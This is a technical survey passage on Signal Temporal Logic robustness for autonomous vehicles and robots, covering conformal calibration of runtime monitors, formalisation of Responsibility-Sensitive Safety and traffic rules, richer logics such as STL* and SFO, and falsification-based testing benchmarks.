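A monitor can itself cause the shift. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative lower bound on ρ triggers a safety override, after which the system and the people around it behave differently than in the calibration runs. For example, a pedestrian may keep walking in front of a slow car but step back from a fast one. If an engineer recalibrates on the new behaviour, the error limit changes, which changes the car's plan and the pedestrian's behaviour again.

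Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, avoid this circularity by working in episodes. The car starts with a plan that allows for a large forecast error, such as 2 m. It repeats the plan many times while the program records how far the pedestrian strays from the forecast. The conformal quantile of these errors gives a limit for that plan. Before changing the plan, the program adds a margin to the limit, proportional to the size of the change. If the limit is 1.2 m and the new plan can move the pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 m, the new plan has to allow for 1.4 m.

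The safety measure is the largest amount by which the separation falls below its limit, which equals −ρ for "always keep the distance". The guarantee holds for every episode, provided that small changes in the plan cause only proportionally small changes in the pedestrian's path. This assumption is questionable when a person is deciding whether to cross, because a slight change in the car's speed can make them go instead of wait.

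In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and derives conditions under which the process settles. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the episode-by-episode guarantee to teams of robots whose errors depend on each other. Each mission gets one score per type of robot, so robots within a mission can influence each other without invalidating the ranking argument. The requirement can allow some failures, for example if only four of five robots must keep their tracking errors within limits. As in the work on pedestrians, the guarantee needs a bound on how much changing the safety margin can change the errors. Cherenson and Panagou contrast this guarantee with those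 of methods that continuously adjust their limits during operation, which cover only the long-run average failure rate.

None of these three methods calibrates ρ for general STL formulas. However, a monitor could use a limit on how far a pedestrian strays from the forecast to compute a bound on ρ with the indirect method.

### Reading predicate values from images

A system that relies on cameras doesn't measure the gap directly, so a neural network has to estimate the predicate values from images. Hoxha and colleagues calibrate such a network for formulas about the past, which need no forecast, so all the error comes from perception. The researchers want one network and one calibration to work for many formulas, because requirements can change after deployment.

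Two monitor designs differ in what they estimate. The rolling monitor estimates seven predicate values at each step, such as the clearance in front, and computes ρ from its stored values. The semantic-basis monitor estimates ρ directly for 70 simple formulas, each of which applies "always" or "eventually" to one predicate over one of five time windows. It then uses minima and maxima to compute ρ for any combination of these formulas with "and" and "or". If the lower bounds on all 70 values are correct, the bound for every combination is also correct, because raising an input never lowers a minimum or a maximum.

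The weaker of the two guarantees has a 90% probability of holding at one random instant of an episode, while the stronger has a 90% probability of holding throughout the episode.

In a simulated crossing with a robot and three pedestrians, the rolling monitor was better than the semantic-basis monitor over short windows but worse over long ones. For "the front has been clear for the last 16 steps", the rolling monitor subtracted 2.25 from its estimate of ρ, while the semantic-basis monitor subtracted 0.56. The rolling monitor allows for error in every stored reading before combining them, much as the indirect method does with forecast states.

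Hoxha and colleagues then used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 scenarios for calibration and 567 for testing. They generated the images as 64-by-64-pixel views from above, so the test covers real traffic but not glare, dirt or other problems of real cameras. The table gives results under the weaker guarantee for four formulas, each requiring a condition to have held for the last 0.4 s.

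| Instants at which the formula is true | Semantic-basis: instants certified | Semantic-basis: violations certified | Rolling: instants certified | Rolling: violations certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (clear in front) | 96.9% | – | 91.0% | – |
| 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 16.3% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 0.3% |

The lower bounds were correct at more than 90% of instants for every formula. But in the second row, the semantic-basis monitor certified the formula as true at nearly a third of the instants when it was false. These errors made up only about 1.3% of all instants, well within the 10% that the guarantee allows. A guarantee averaged over all instants can therefore still let a monitor miss many of the violations it should warn about.

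Under the stronger guarantee, neither monitor certified a violation, but both certified much less. The semantic-basis monitor's share fell from 96.9% to 64.1% in the first row and from 32.6% to 4.3% in the third.

### Predicates defined by example images

Some conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", are hard to express as a number. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an engineer to specify them with example images. An existing neural network converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together. The predicate value is a threshold minus the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the nearest example. The usual rules for ρ then apply.

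In one example, the formula is "the object is never grasped" and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance to the "not grasped" examples rises from 0.327 to 0.427, so ρ is about −0.02. The gripper has grasped the object in the last frame. ρ is in units of embedding distance, so it does not translate into centimetres or seconds.

Only the threshold needs calibration. One option is to choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the monitor detects). The other is to use conformal prediction, which takes the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the condition truly holds, and sets the threshold to a quantile of these largest distances. With a chosen probability, the monitor then detects the condition in every frame where it holds in a new run.

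This guarantee covers missed detections of a single predicate, but not false detections or whole formulas. It helps with "never enter the danger zone", where the dangerous mistake is to miss an entry, but it does not limit the dangerous mistake for "eventually reach the goal", which is to detect an arrival that never happened.

In a simulated navigation task, the conformal threshold raised the recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered the precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Across three sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, the F1-optimal threshold gave an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the best competing method based on embeddings. The conformal threshold, which provides the guarantee, gave an average of 0.789, slightly below the competing method.

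On recordings of real robot arms performing five multi-step tasks, the monitor had an average F1 score of 0.813 and identified the order of the steps correctly in four of them. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, scored 0.390, but it is a weak baseline by the standards of late 2026.

A separate test on 15 real recordings showed how the method fails when different situations look alike. An open gripper approaching an object resembles one that has just released it, and the release detector marked almost every frame as a release, so its precision was only 0.16. The monitor confirmed "grasp, then release" in all 15 recordings, but every recording contained that sequence, so a monitor that always reported it would have scored the same.

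## Writing driving and robot rules as formulas

Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not give that distance in metres. An engineer has to choose a predicate for this rule before computing ρ, and much of the work of turning driving rules and robot tasks into STL consists of making such choices. Some requirements also need comparisons that STL cannot express.

### A safe following distance

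*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. RSS formalises the legal duty of care through five common-sense rules, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind". It defines what each driver has to do so that no collision happens if everyone complies. It does not guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded on a busy highway cannot stop the others from hitting it.

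For two cars in one lane, the safe distance is the smallest gap that avoids a collision in a particular worst case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car accelerates for its whole response time, then brakes only moderately until it stops. The formula is

d = v_r · T + ½ · A · T² + (v_r + A · T)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and T is the response time, which RSS papers write as ρ. A is the rear car's highest acceleration during T, b is the least braking it applies afterwards, and B is the hardest braking of the front car.

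Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with T = 1 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. For the predicate gap − d ≥ 0, a gap of 60 m gives a robustness degree of +3.5 m.

Small errors in measured speed can exhaust that margin. If the rear car's true speed is 20.5 m/s, the safe distance rises to about 59.8 m, so an error of 0.5 m/s uses 3.3 m of the 3.5 m margin. If the front car is also 0.5 m/s slower than measured, the safe distance is 61.0 m and the same gap breaks the rule. At these speeds, each extra metre per second of rear speed adds about T + (v_r + A · T)/b = 6.5 m to d. This increase grows with speed, reaching 11.5 m at 40 m/s, so the predicate has a Lipschitz constant only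 if the engineer sets a maximum speed.

The score also depends on assumptions about the other driver. With B = 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance is 61.5 m and the 60 m gap scores −1.5 m. With no limit on B, the rear car must treat the front car as if it were standing still, and the safe distance is 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a large B makes the model cover more real situations but causes extremely defensive driving. They want regulators to set the values. A score of +3.5 m is a margin over an assumed worst case, so a negative score does not mean a crash is close.

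### The response rule and its timing

Requiring gap ≥ d at every instant would be too strict, because another car can cut in. RSS instead defines a proper response. When the gap becomes dangerous, the rear car may do anything for T seconds except accelerate by more than A. After that it has to brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, write this as

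□( (S ∧ ○¬S) → ○P ), where

P = S R[0,T) (a_r ≤ A ∧ a_f ≥ −B) ∧ S R[T,∞) (a_r ≤ −b ∧ a_f ≥ −B).

S stands for "the gap is greater than d", and a_r and a_f are the accelerations of the rear and front cars. Of the two new operators, ○ ("next") evaluates a formula at the following sample, and R ("release") requires its right side to hold at every instant in the interval until its left side has held. The robustness of R is the infimum, over instants t′ in the interval, of the larger of the right side's robustness at t′ and the left side's highest robustness up to t′.

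The left side of the implication is true at the last safe sample before a dangerous one. The ○ in front of P makes P apply from the first dangerous sample, so the braking duty begins exactly T seconds after that sample.

In an example with the same parameters and a sample every half second, the front car brakes at 2 m/s² until 1.5 s, and at 2 s the rear car starts braking at 4.5 m/s².

| t (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
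|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap (m) | 60 | 59.75 | 59 | 57.75 | 56.25 | 55.31 |
| safe distance d (m) | 56.5 | 58.94 | 61.25 | 63.44 | 63.44 | 49.45 |
| gap − d (m) | 3.5 | 0.81 | −2.25 | −5.69 | −7.19 | 5.87 |
| a_r (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The gap becomes dangerous at 1 s, so the rear car has to brake from 2 s. It brakes 0.5 m/s² harder than required, and the gap is safe again by 2.5 s. The braking predicate determines the formula's value, which is therefore 0.5 m/s².

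The formula has a weakness that appears when the rear car never brakes. The braking predicate is then −4 at 2 s, but ρ is only −0.81. This value comes from the trigger, because the gap at 0.5 s was just 0.81 m above the safe distance and the maximum in the implication keeps the smaller shortfall. The size of a violation's score can never exceed the last safe margin, which shrinks as the sampling rate rises. With 100 samples a second, that margin would be a few centimetres here, and a driver who ignored the danger completely would score just below zero.

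An engineer can avoid this by giving S the values +∞ and −∞ instead of a value in metres. The careless driver then scores −4. The sign is still correct, but the size only accounts for errors in the accelerations.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' case study seems to use S in this way. In a recorded highway scene sampled every 0.1 s, one car moved in front of another at 4.5 s. The gap was dangerous at 5.5 and 5.6 s, but for less than the 0.5 s response time, so the rear car did not have to brake. The gap became dangerous again at 5.9 s and stayed so, and the duty to brake at 4 m/s² began at 6.4 s. The monitor returned ρ = −7.00 and traced it to the braking predicate at 6.4 s, which means that the rear car was accelerating at 3 m/s². If S were in metres, a score of −7 would require the gap to go from 7 m above the safe distance to 7 m below it within 0.1 s.

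The full rule also covers sideways distance. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, and the driver must respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. In continuous time, both almost never become unsafe at the same instant, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues often saw this in sampled data, so they added a case in which either response is enough. They also added a rule for recordings that begin in danger, because the trigger needs a change from safe to dangerous. This roughly doubled the number of violations they found.

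Because the formula puts the front car's braking limit on the right side of the implication, it is false if the front car brakes harder than B, even if the rear car responded properly. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) constrains only the car under test, because the other cars in its simulations move as freely as possible.

STL can also describe dangerous situations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Mansion, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) uses STL and the RSS distance to define a class of critical scenarios from an international standard on testing automated vehicles.

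### Formalising traffic law

RSS is a proposal by researchers, while traffic law already exists and is deliberately vague. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that the wording is imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. They formalised rules for German motorways using the national road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers.

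They first collected the passages on a rule and rewrote them as one precise statement in ordinary language, which lawyers could check. Then they defined predicates and combined them in metric temporal logic. The monitor receives each predicate as true or false, so this version reports whether the rule holds but not by what margin.

The safe-distance rule shows why the intermediate statement helps. A car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle cut in less than t_c seconds ago. The formula expresses this exception with past operators, which check whether a cut-in began in the last t_c seconds. A cut-in begins when the cut-in predicate is true and was false just before.

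Other rules were harder to make precise:

| Rule | What the wording leaves open | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| no abrupt braking without reason | what counts as a reason | braking is acceptable below a threshold, below a threshold relative to the vehicle ahead, or when the safe distance is already violated |
| no driving so slowly that it impedes traffic | how slow is too slow | with no vehicle ahead, the car should drive at its maximum allowed speed or the speed suggested for the road |
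| no driving faster than traffic on the left | when exceptions apply | allowed at slightly higher speed past queues or congestion, across a broad lane marking, or from an access ramp beside normally flowing traffic |
| an emergency lane in congestion | which way to move | cars in the leftmost lane keep left and all others keep right, or everyone uses the rightmost lane if the road is too narrow |

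These formulas have little temporal structure. The braking rule is just "always not unnecessary braking", and the predicate "unnecessary braking" contains all the legal content. Terms such as "congestion" and "slightly higher speed" each need a numerical definition, and changing a definition can change the verdict.

The rule on merging traffic forbids a car from moving into the right lane when a vehicle ahead is about to enter from a ramp. The formula expresses "about to enter" as "will eventually be on the main carriageway". A monitor can check this on a recording, but a car on the road would have to predict it. The formula also uses "eventually" without a time limit for the car's own lane change, so, read literally, it forbids a move to the right even long after both vehicles have passed the ramp. This makes little difference on short recordings.

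Many of the rules apply to every nearby vehicle. An engineer can evaluate the formula once per vehicle and take the minimum robustness, since the car must follow the rule for all of them. RSS is designed so that each nearby car limits the acceleration separately, and meeting the strictest limit satisfies all the others.

Rules can also conflict. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, a car cannot both stay in its lane and make progress, so the formula joining the two rules with "and" is false whatever the car does. Halder and colleagues rank rules strictly, with progress above lane keeping, so a difference of 0.001 in a higher rule would outweigh any difference in the rules below it. They therefore sort violations into a few levels per rule, such as one for collisions and three for leaving the lane. They reason that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h is practically the same, while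 exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse.

### Scoring a predicate by simulated futures

Some predicates have an obvious margin. One vehicle is in front of another if its rear is ahead of the other's front bumper, and the difference between these two positions gives a margin in metres. The predicate "in the same lane" has no such obvious margin, because Maierhofer and colleagues define it by listing the lanes that each vehicle occupies and checking whether the lists share an entry, which gives only true or false.

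Gressenbuch and Althoff had earlier scored this predicate with a hand-made formula. They divided the signed distance to the lanes that the other vehicle occupies by a constant to keep the result between −1 and 1. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) criticise this approach in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*. The constant has to be large enough for rare cases in which vehicles are far apart, so ordinary scores are all close to zero. The score also ignores speed, so two cars side by side in a lane get the same value whether they are holding their positions or one is drifting out.

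Their alternative, model predictive robustness, asks how likely the predicate is to keep its present truth value:

1. Record whether the predicate is true or false now.
2. Simulate many possible paths for the car over the next 1.5 s, and combine them with predicted or recorded paths of the other vehicles.
3. At each time step, find the share of simulated futures in which the predicate still has its present truth value. Average these shares over the horizon to get P.
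4. Rescale P with the smallest and largest values seen in a data set, and add a minus sign if the predicate is false now.

If the predicate is true, the score is (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min), where P is the share of simulated futures in which the predicate holds, averaged over the horizon, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest values of P found when the predicate is true. For "in the same lane", Lin and colleagues found that these were 0.19 and 0.99. If two cars share a lane and P is 80%, the score is about 0.76. If one of them is drifting and P is 30%, the score is about 0.14. The usual minima and maxima then combine these scores.

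Simulating 1,000 paths for each score is too slow for a moving car, and the real future paths of other vehicles are unknown. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function from examples, to predict the score from current positions, speeds and lane distances. Prediction took less than 5 ms per predicate. On data from German highways, the new scores for "in the same lane" covered 1.96 of a possible range of 2, compared with 0.47 for the hand-made ones. Relative speed mattered as well as distance to the lane boundaries.

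The predicted scores almost always had the right sign, with an average precision and recall of 0.9999. This is weak evidence that the predictions are good, because the predicate's current truth value is one of the inputs.

Lin and colleagues also added the scores to a path planner and tested it on 100 highway scenes. With model predictive robustness, 88% of the planned paths scored higher than the human driver's path, compared with 54% with hand-made scores. The two percentages use different measures, so they do not show that the first planner obeyed the rules better. In an example scene, both planners braked to restore a safe distance that the human driver had failed to keep, but the one with hand-made scores braked harder.

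The new score does not provide the tolerance in metres that the perturbation theorem gives. It is also a probability only with respect to the simulated paths, which do not reflect how people drive because Lin and colleagues drew their end points evenly from a wide range of speeds and positions.

Rescaling can also amplify noise. For "brakes abruptly", P ranged only from 0.387 to 0.415 when the predicate was true, so a difference of one percentage point in P changes the score by 0.35. With 1,000 simulated paths, P can differ by about one percentage point by chance alone.

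### Robot tasks

Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least 1.5 m from people for 20 s and get within half a metre of its goal in that time:

□[0,20](distance to nearest person ≥ 1.5) ∧ ♦[0,20](distance to goal ≤ 0.5).

| t (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance to nearest person (m) | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| distance to goal (m) | 12 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |

The "always" part has a margin of 0.3 m, from the reading at 10 s, and the "eventually" part has a margin of 0.4 m, so ρ is the smaller of the two, 0.3 m. The size of the goal region limits ρ. Since the distance to the goal cannot be negative, the margin of the "eventually" part never exceeds 0.5 m, and even a robot that stays 5 m away from everyone scores at most 0.5 m. An engineer has to allow for such limits when comparing ρ across tasks.

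Tumova and colleagues give further examples of rules for an office robot, such as visiting the kitchen every hour and the other rooms every other hour. In STL, the kitchen rule is "always, eventually within an hour, in the kitchen". A natural value for the predicate "in the kitchen" is the distance to the nearest wall, positive inside the room and negative outside. A robot that barely enters the room therefore scores close to zero.

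A deadline is harder for a planner to handle than a permanent limit, because ρ for "eventually" rises only when the robot gets closer to the goal than before. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) turn the deadline into a moving limit in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*. In their example, a robot starts at x = −2 and must satisfy □[0,10](x ≥ −4) ∧ ♦[0,5](x ≥ 0). They replace the "eventually" part with x + 5 − t ≥ 0 for the first five steps, which requires x ≥ −5 at the start and x ≥ 0 at t = 5. The robot can wait at −2 until t = 3, but then has to advance by one unit per step. The new condition is stricter than the original because it rules out a robot that reaches 0 early and then moves back below the limit before t = 5.

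People can make mistakes when writing such formulas. Halder and colleagues mention user studies that cast doubt on how well people interpret STL, but add that in practice experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. Tumova and colleagues describe methods that learn formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour, and others that use large language models to translate ordinary sentences into logic.

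### What plain STL cannot express

An STL predicate refers to only one instant, so the engineer has to fix its thresholds in advance. Fixed thresholds are enough to specify an oscillation between known levels. For example, the formula □(♦[0,2](x ≥ 1) ∧ ♦[0,2](x ≤ −1)) requires x to keep returning to both levels. Fixed thresholds are not enough to specify an oscillation around an unknown level, a local maximum, or a limit on how much a quantity may change.

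STL\* is STL with the freeze operator, which stores the current value for later comparison. The rule that the car's gap must never shrink by more than 5 m within a second becomes

□[0,5] g\*. □[0,1](gap ≥ g\* − 5),

where g\* is the gap at the instant that the outer "always" is checking. In the original car recording, the gap falls from 20 to 14 m in the first second, which exceeds the limit by 1 m, so ρ = −1 m. The usual rules for minima and maxima still apply, but the tolerance changes. A predicate that compares two readings can be wrong by the errors of both, so a score of 1 m covers errors of up to only 0.5 m per reading.

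Ghorbel and Prabhu give examples of requirements that seem to need two frozen values at once. One requires a signal to settle within 20% of the average of its values at two earlier events, and another requires it to be a rectangular pulse whose height is not known in advance. They conjecture, but do not prove, that one frozen value is not enough to express these requirements.

Their formula for a local maximum freezes the current value and requires the signal to stay at or below it for the next five seconds. It doesn't check earlier values, so a steadily falling signal satisfies it at every instant. Its robustness can also never exceed zero, because the window includes the present, when the signal equals the frozen value. Starting the window slightly later fixes this second problem.

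Formulas in Signal First-Order Logic (SFO) can also include "there is a time" or "there is a value" and use that time or value in calculations. Bakhirkin and colleagues introduced SFO with yes/no verdicts, and *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) added a robustness degree. This degree is the supremum over all choices for "there is" and the infimum for "for all", and its sign still matches the verdict.

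A formula can check whether the gap in the car's recording settles after the dip at 2 s without specifying a distance. Suppose the gap must start settling within two seconds of the dip and then stay within 1.5 m of some constant r for another two seconds. The three possible windows contain gaps of 9, 12 and 16 m; 12, 16 and 18 m; and 16, 18 and 17 m. The best r for each window is halfway between its lowest and highest gaps, so the score is 1.5 m minus half the difference between them. The last window has the highest score, 0.5 m, with r = 17 m.

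Chalupa and colleagues' own example works the same way. After a switch turns on, a signal must settle within 10 time units and then stay within 0.5 of some level for 8 more. After one switch, the signal settles perfectly and scores 0.5, the highest possible value. After another, it keeps oscillating, and even in the 8-unit window where it varies least, its values span 1.25, so it scores 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Shifting the highest value down and the lowest up by 0.125 would be just enough to satisfy the requirement.

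SFO can also relate durations. For example, it can require that when one signal rises, another later rises with a rise time within 10% of the first's. Chalupa and colleagues state that SFO is strictly more expressive than STL\*, which cannot express exact constraints on a signal's slope. Other researchers have instead extended STL with sliding-window and integral operators to express requirements on accumulated quantities, such as a machine's average power consumption in a certain mode.

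More expressive logics take more computation to monitor. Ghorbel and Prabhu's program needed about 22 minutes to give a yes/no verdict on 1,000 samples for a formula with three nested frozen values. Chalupa and colleagues' online monitor accepts only formulas about the past and formulas with bounded response times that it can rewrite as formulas about the past.

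## Testing and supervising vehicles and robots

Engineers can use the robustness degree ρ to test a car or robot before release, by searching simulations for a run that breaks a rule. A monitor can also use it during operation, to make the machine react when it comes close to breaking a rule. The evidence for testing is stronger, because researchers have compared search tools with each other and with random guessing, while the evidence for supervision comes almost entirely from simulators and recordings.

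### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification is a search for a simulated run with negative ρ. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a scenario, such as starting positions, speeds and a pattern of braking.
2. Simulate it and record the signals.
3. Compute ρ.
4. Stop if ρ is negative. Otherwise, let an optimiser use the results so far to choose the next scenario.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car, and the car starts braking at 8 m/s² half a second later. The rule is that the car must never reach the pedestrian, and the search may vary only the car's speed before braking, between 5 and 20 m/s. ρ is the distance left when the car stops, or minus the overshoot if the car would stop past the pedestrian.

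| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Verdict | ρ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | yes | 18.8 |
| 15 | 21.6 | yes | 8.4 |
| 18 | 29.3 | yes | 0.8 |
| 19 | 32.1 | no | −2.1 |

The first three verdicts are the same, so they give an optimiser no direction. The falling ρ shows that it should try higher speeds.

In this example, about one speed in nine breaks the rule, so random sampling would soon find a failure too. Guidance matters more when a failure requires several conditions at once. If three independent quantities must each lie in the worst tenth of their ranges, only one random scenario in a thousand fails.

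Scenarios often include signals that vary over time. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) describe a car that uses cruise control to follow another car in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. The front driver's acceleration has 201 samples, too many to search one by one, so they vary only the first and last values and draw a straight line between them. For one choice of inputs, ρ is about −1.08 for the rule that the gap must stay above zero from time 5 onwards.

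The optimiser can get stuck at a scenario where every small change raises ρ, even though a very different scenario would fail. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a scenario with a higher ρ. The example code in *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019) uses this method to vary a pedestrian's speed and a car's initial speed and position, and stops at the first violation.

### Guided search against random search

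A yearly competition measures how much such guidance helps. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools with uniform random sampling. Each tool had ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The test systems are mostly components and simplified models, such as an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a chain of five cars and a pacemaker, and none is a complete self-driving system.

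The table shows the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations per success in parentheses. All the tools had to use the same form of input signal.

| Requirement | Random | Part-X | ForeSee | ARIsTEO | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (30.5) | 8 (473) | 0 | 10 (1) |
| fuel mixture stays near its target after a throttle jump | 0 | 10 (34.3) | 10 (2.5) | 10 (5.9) | 10 (1.3) |
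| after a shift into third gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (2.2) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (1.7) |
| if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, car speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (308) | 10 (252) | 4 (982) | 9 (317) |

The top row shows the case where ρ helps most. To exceed 120, the driver has to keep the throttle high and the brake nearly off for most of the 20 seconds. Random inputs almost always include hard braking, and all 15,000 random simulations stayed below the limit. Because ρ is 120 minus the top speed, faster runs get lower values, which a search can use to move toward a violation. Part-X, which divides the inputs into regions and estimates ρ in each, needed about 30 simulations to find one.

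GLLMPro gives a large language model, a 2025 version of GPT-5, the requirement and the results so far, and prompts it for new inputs. Its success in that row is not evidence that ρ helps, because every attempt succeeded on its first simulation, before the model had received any value of ρ. The model could presumably infer from the requirement and the input names that the driver should press the throttle and leave the brake alone. In the fuel test, ForeSee and GLLMPro needed so few simulations that their first guesses probably mattered more than ρ did. The organisers' checker did not confirm the fuel results from either Part-X or ARIsTEO, in ARIsTEO's case because rounding had moved a throttle value onto a forbidden limit.

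Random search did as well as the guided tools on the gear requirement because violations are so common. The last row is more interesting, because violations are rare but ρ can mislead the search. For that requirement,

ρ = max( top engine speed − 3,000, 50 − top car speed in the first 8 s ).

A violation needs a car speed above 50 while the engine speed stays below 3,000. A run that reaches an engine speed of 4,000 has ρ = 1,000 whether the car reaches 70 or 30, because ρ depends only on the engine speed in both cases. A gentle run that reaches an engine speed of 2,900 and a car speed of 30 has ρ = 20. The optimiser therefore moves towards gentle driving and away from the high car speed that a violation also needs.

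ForeSee is designed for this problem of scale. It works on one part of the formula at a time and considers only whether the other parts are true or false, so it never compares engine speed with car speed. It needed about half as many simulations as random search. On a requirement with a single limit on engine speed, where the scale problem doesn't arise, ForeSee succeeded in only seven of ten attempts, while random search succeeded in all ten.

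ARIsTEO did worse than random search in the last row. It searches a fast approximation of the system for failures, then checks them on the real model. This suits models that take hours to simulate, but errors in the approximation can lead the search to the wrong inputs.

Feedback during a run may help a search for violations more than a single value at the end. CRLFal trains a controller by trial and error to cause violations. After each step, it rewards the controller using a causation monitor like the one described earlier, which measures how close the latest sample is to causing a violation. One requirement for the chain of cars is that the last two cars must keep returning to a gap of at least 8 for five seconds. CRLFal found a violation in eight of ten attempts, with an average of 44 simulations per success. ForeSee also succeeded eight times but needed 523 simulations on average, while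 random search and Part-X never succeeded.

The organisers did not name a winner, and a ranking would be hard to justify because the teams put in different amounts of effort. The team behind ATheNA, for example, reverse-engineered each model and wrote an extra score by hand for each requirement. Some other tools also needed tuning for each experiment.

No tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser, which could mean that the system is safe or that violations are hard to find. Part-X is meant to distinguish these cases by estimating what share of all inputs cause a violation. Its 95% upper bound for the condenser was 0.0027% with the fixed form of input. This is weak evidence of safety, because for another requirement on the chain of cars, Part-X reported an upper bound of zero after finding violations in all ten attempts. Random search found violations of that requirement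 in six of ten attempts, which suggests that about one input in 1,600 violates it.

### Cars with learned perception

Self-driving cars often use neural networks to find other road users in camera images. An error in one image may do no harm, because the car gets another a moment later. Tuncali and colleagues therefore test the whole loop of perception, planning and control in a simulator with rendered camera images and models of lidar and radar. Their tool, Sim-ATAV, extends S-TaLiRo.

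Many properties of a scene, such as a car's model and colour, have no natural order that an optimiser could follow. Ten such properties with four options each give more than a million combinations. Tuncali and colleagues use covering arrays, which are short lists of tests that include every combination of options for any two properties, or for any three or more if the engineer chooses. Covering every pair in this example takes a few dozen tests.

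Their images show that detection can depend on a combination of features. A neural network detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were both white, it missed the car but found the pedestrian. With a different model of white car, it found the car but missed the pedestrian, so a rule such as "the network misses white cars" would be wrong.

The covering array handles these discrete properties, and falsification searches the continuous ones, such as positions and speeds. One set of experiments used 195 covering-array tests and then up to 300 more simulations for each requirement. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) had already applied the same combination of methods to a car with camera-based perception.

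The five requirements in the 2019 paper cover more than collisions:

| Requirement | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| no collision | the car comes closer than a tiny distance to an object |
| timely detection | a sensor fails to detect a visible object for longer than t₁ |
| accurate location | the estimated position of a visible object stays too far off for longer than t₁ |
| no collision after a sensor fault | a collision follows soon after a sensor has failed on a visible object for t₁ |
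| comfortable braking | the car brakes hard for too long with no collision predicted, or brakes and releases three times in quick succession |

The fourth requirement separates perception errors that precede a crash from harmless ones. A violation gives the engineer a run to investigate, though Tuncali and colleagues point out that it does not prove the sensor caused the crash. The requirement for timely detection uses true-or-false conditions, so on its own it gives an optimiser little guidance. Position error is measured in metres, so it can indicate whether the search is getting closer to a violation.

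A search can also find failures that no driver could have avoided. If the search controls the other cars and the rule is "never collide", ρ is lowest when another car drives straight into the one under test. Tuncali and colleagues suggest applying the rule only to stationary objects in such tests, or adding conditions that specify when the car should be able to avoid a crash. RSS and similar models of careful driving provide such conditions.

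### Testing against ranked rules

Real traffic often forces a car to break one rule to keep another. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. Its benchmark tests planners against 19 rules in seven groups, ranked from collision avoidance down to passenger comfort. Engineers can change the order, for instance by putting progress above lane rules for an ambulance.

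Most of the rules have an STL formula, and each rule has a score for how badly a drive breaks it. Some scores are ρ with the sign changed, but others correct a weakness of ρ. For "stay on the road", a score based only on the area of the car off the road stops growing once the whole car has left. The benchmark adds a distance term, so a car 20 m into a field scores worse than one on the verge.

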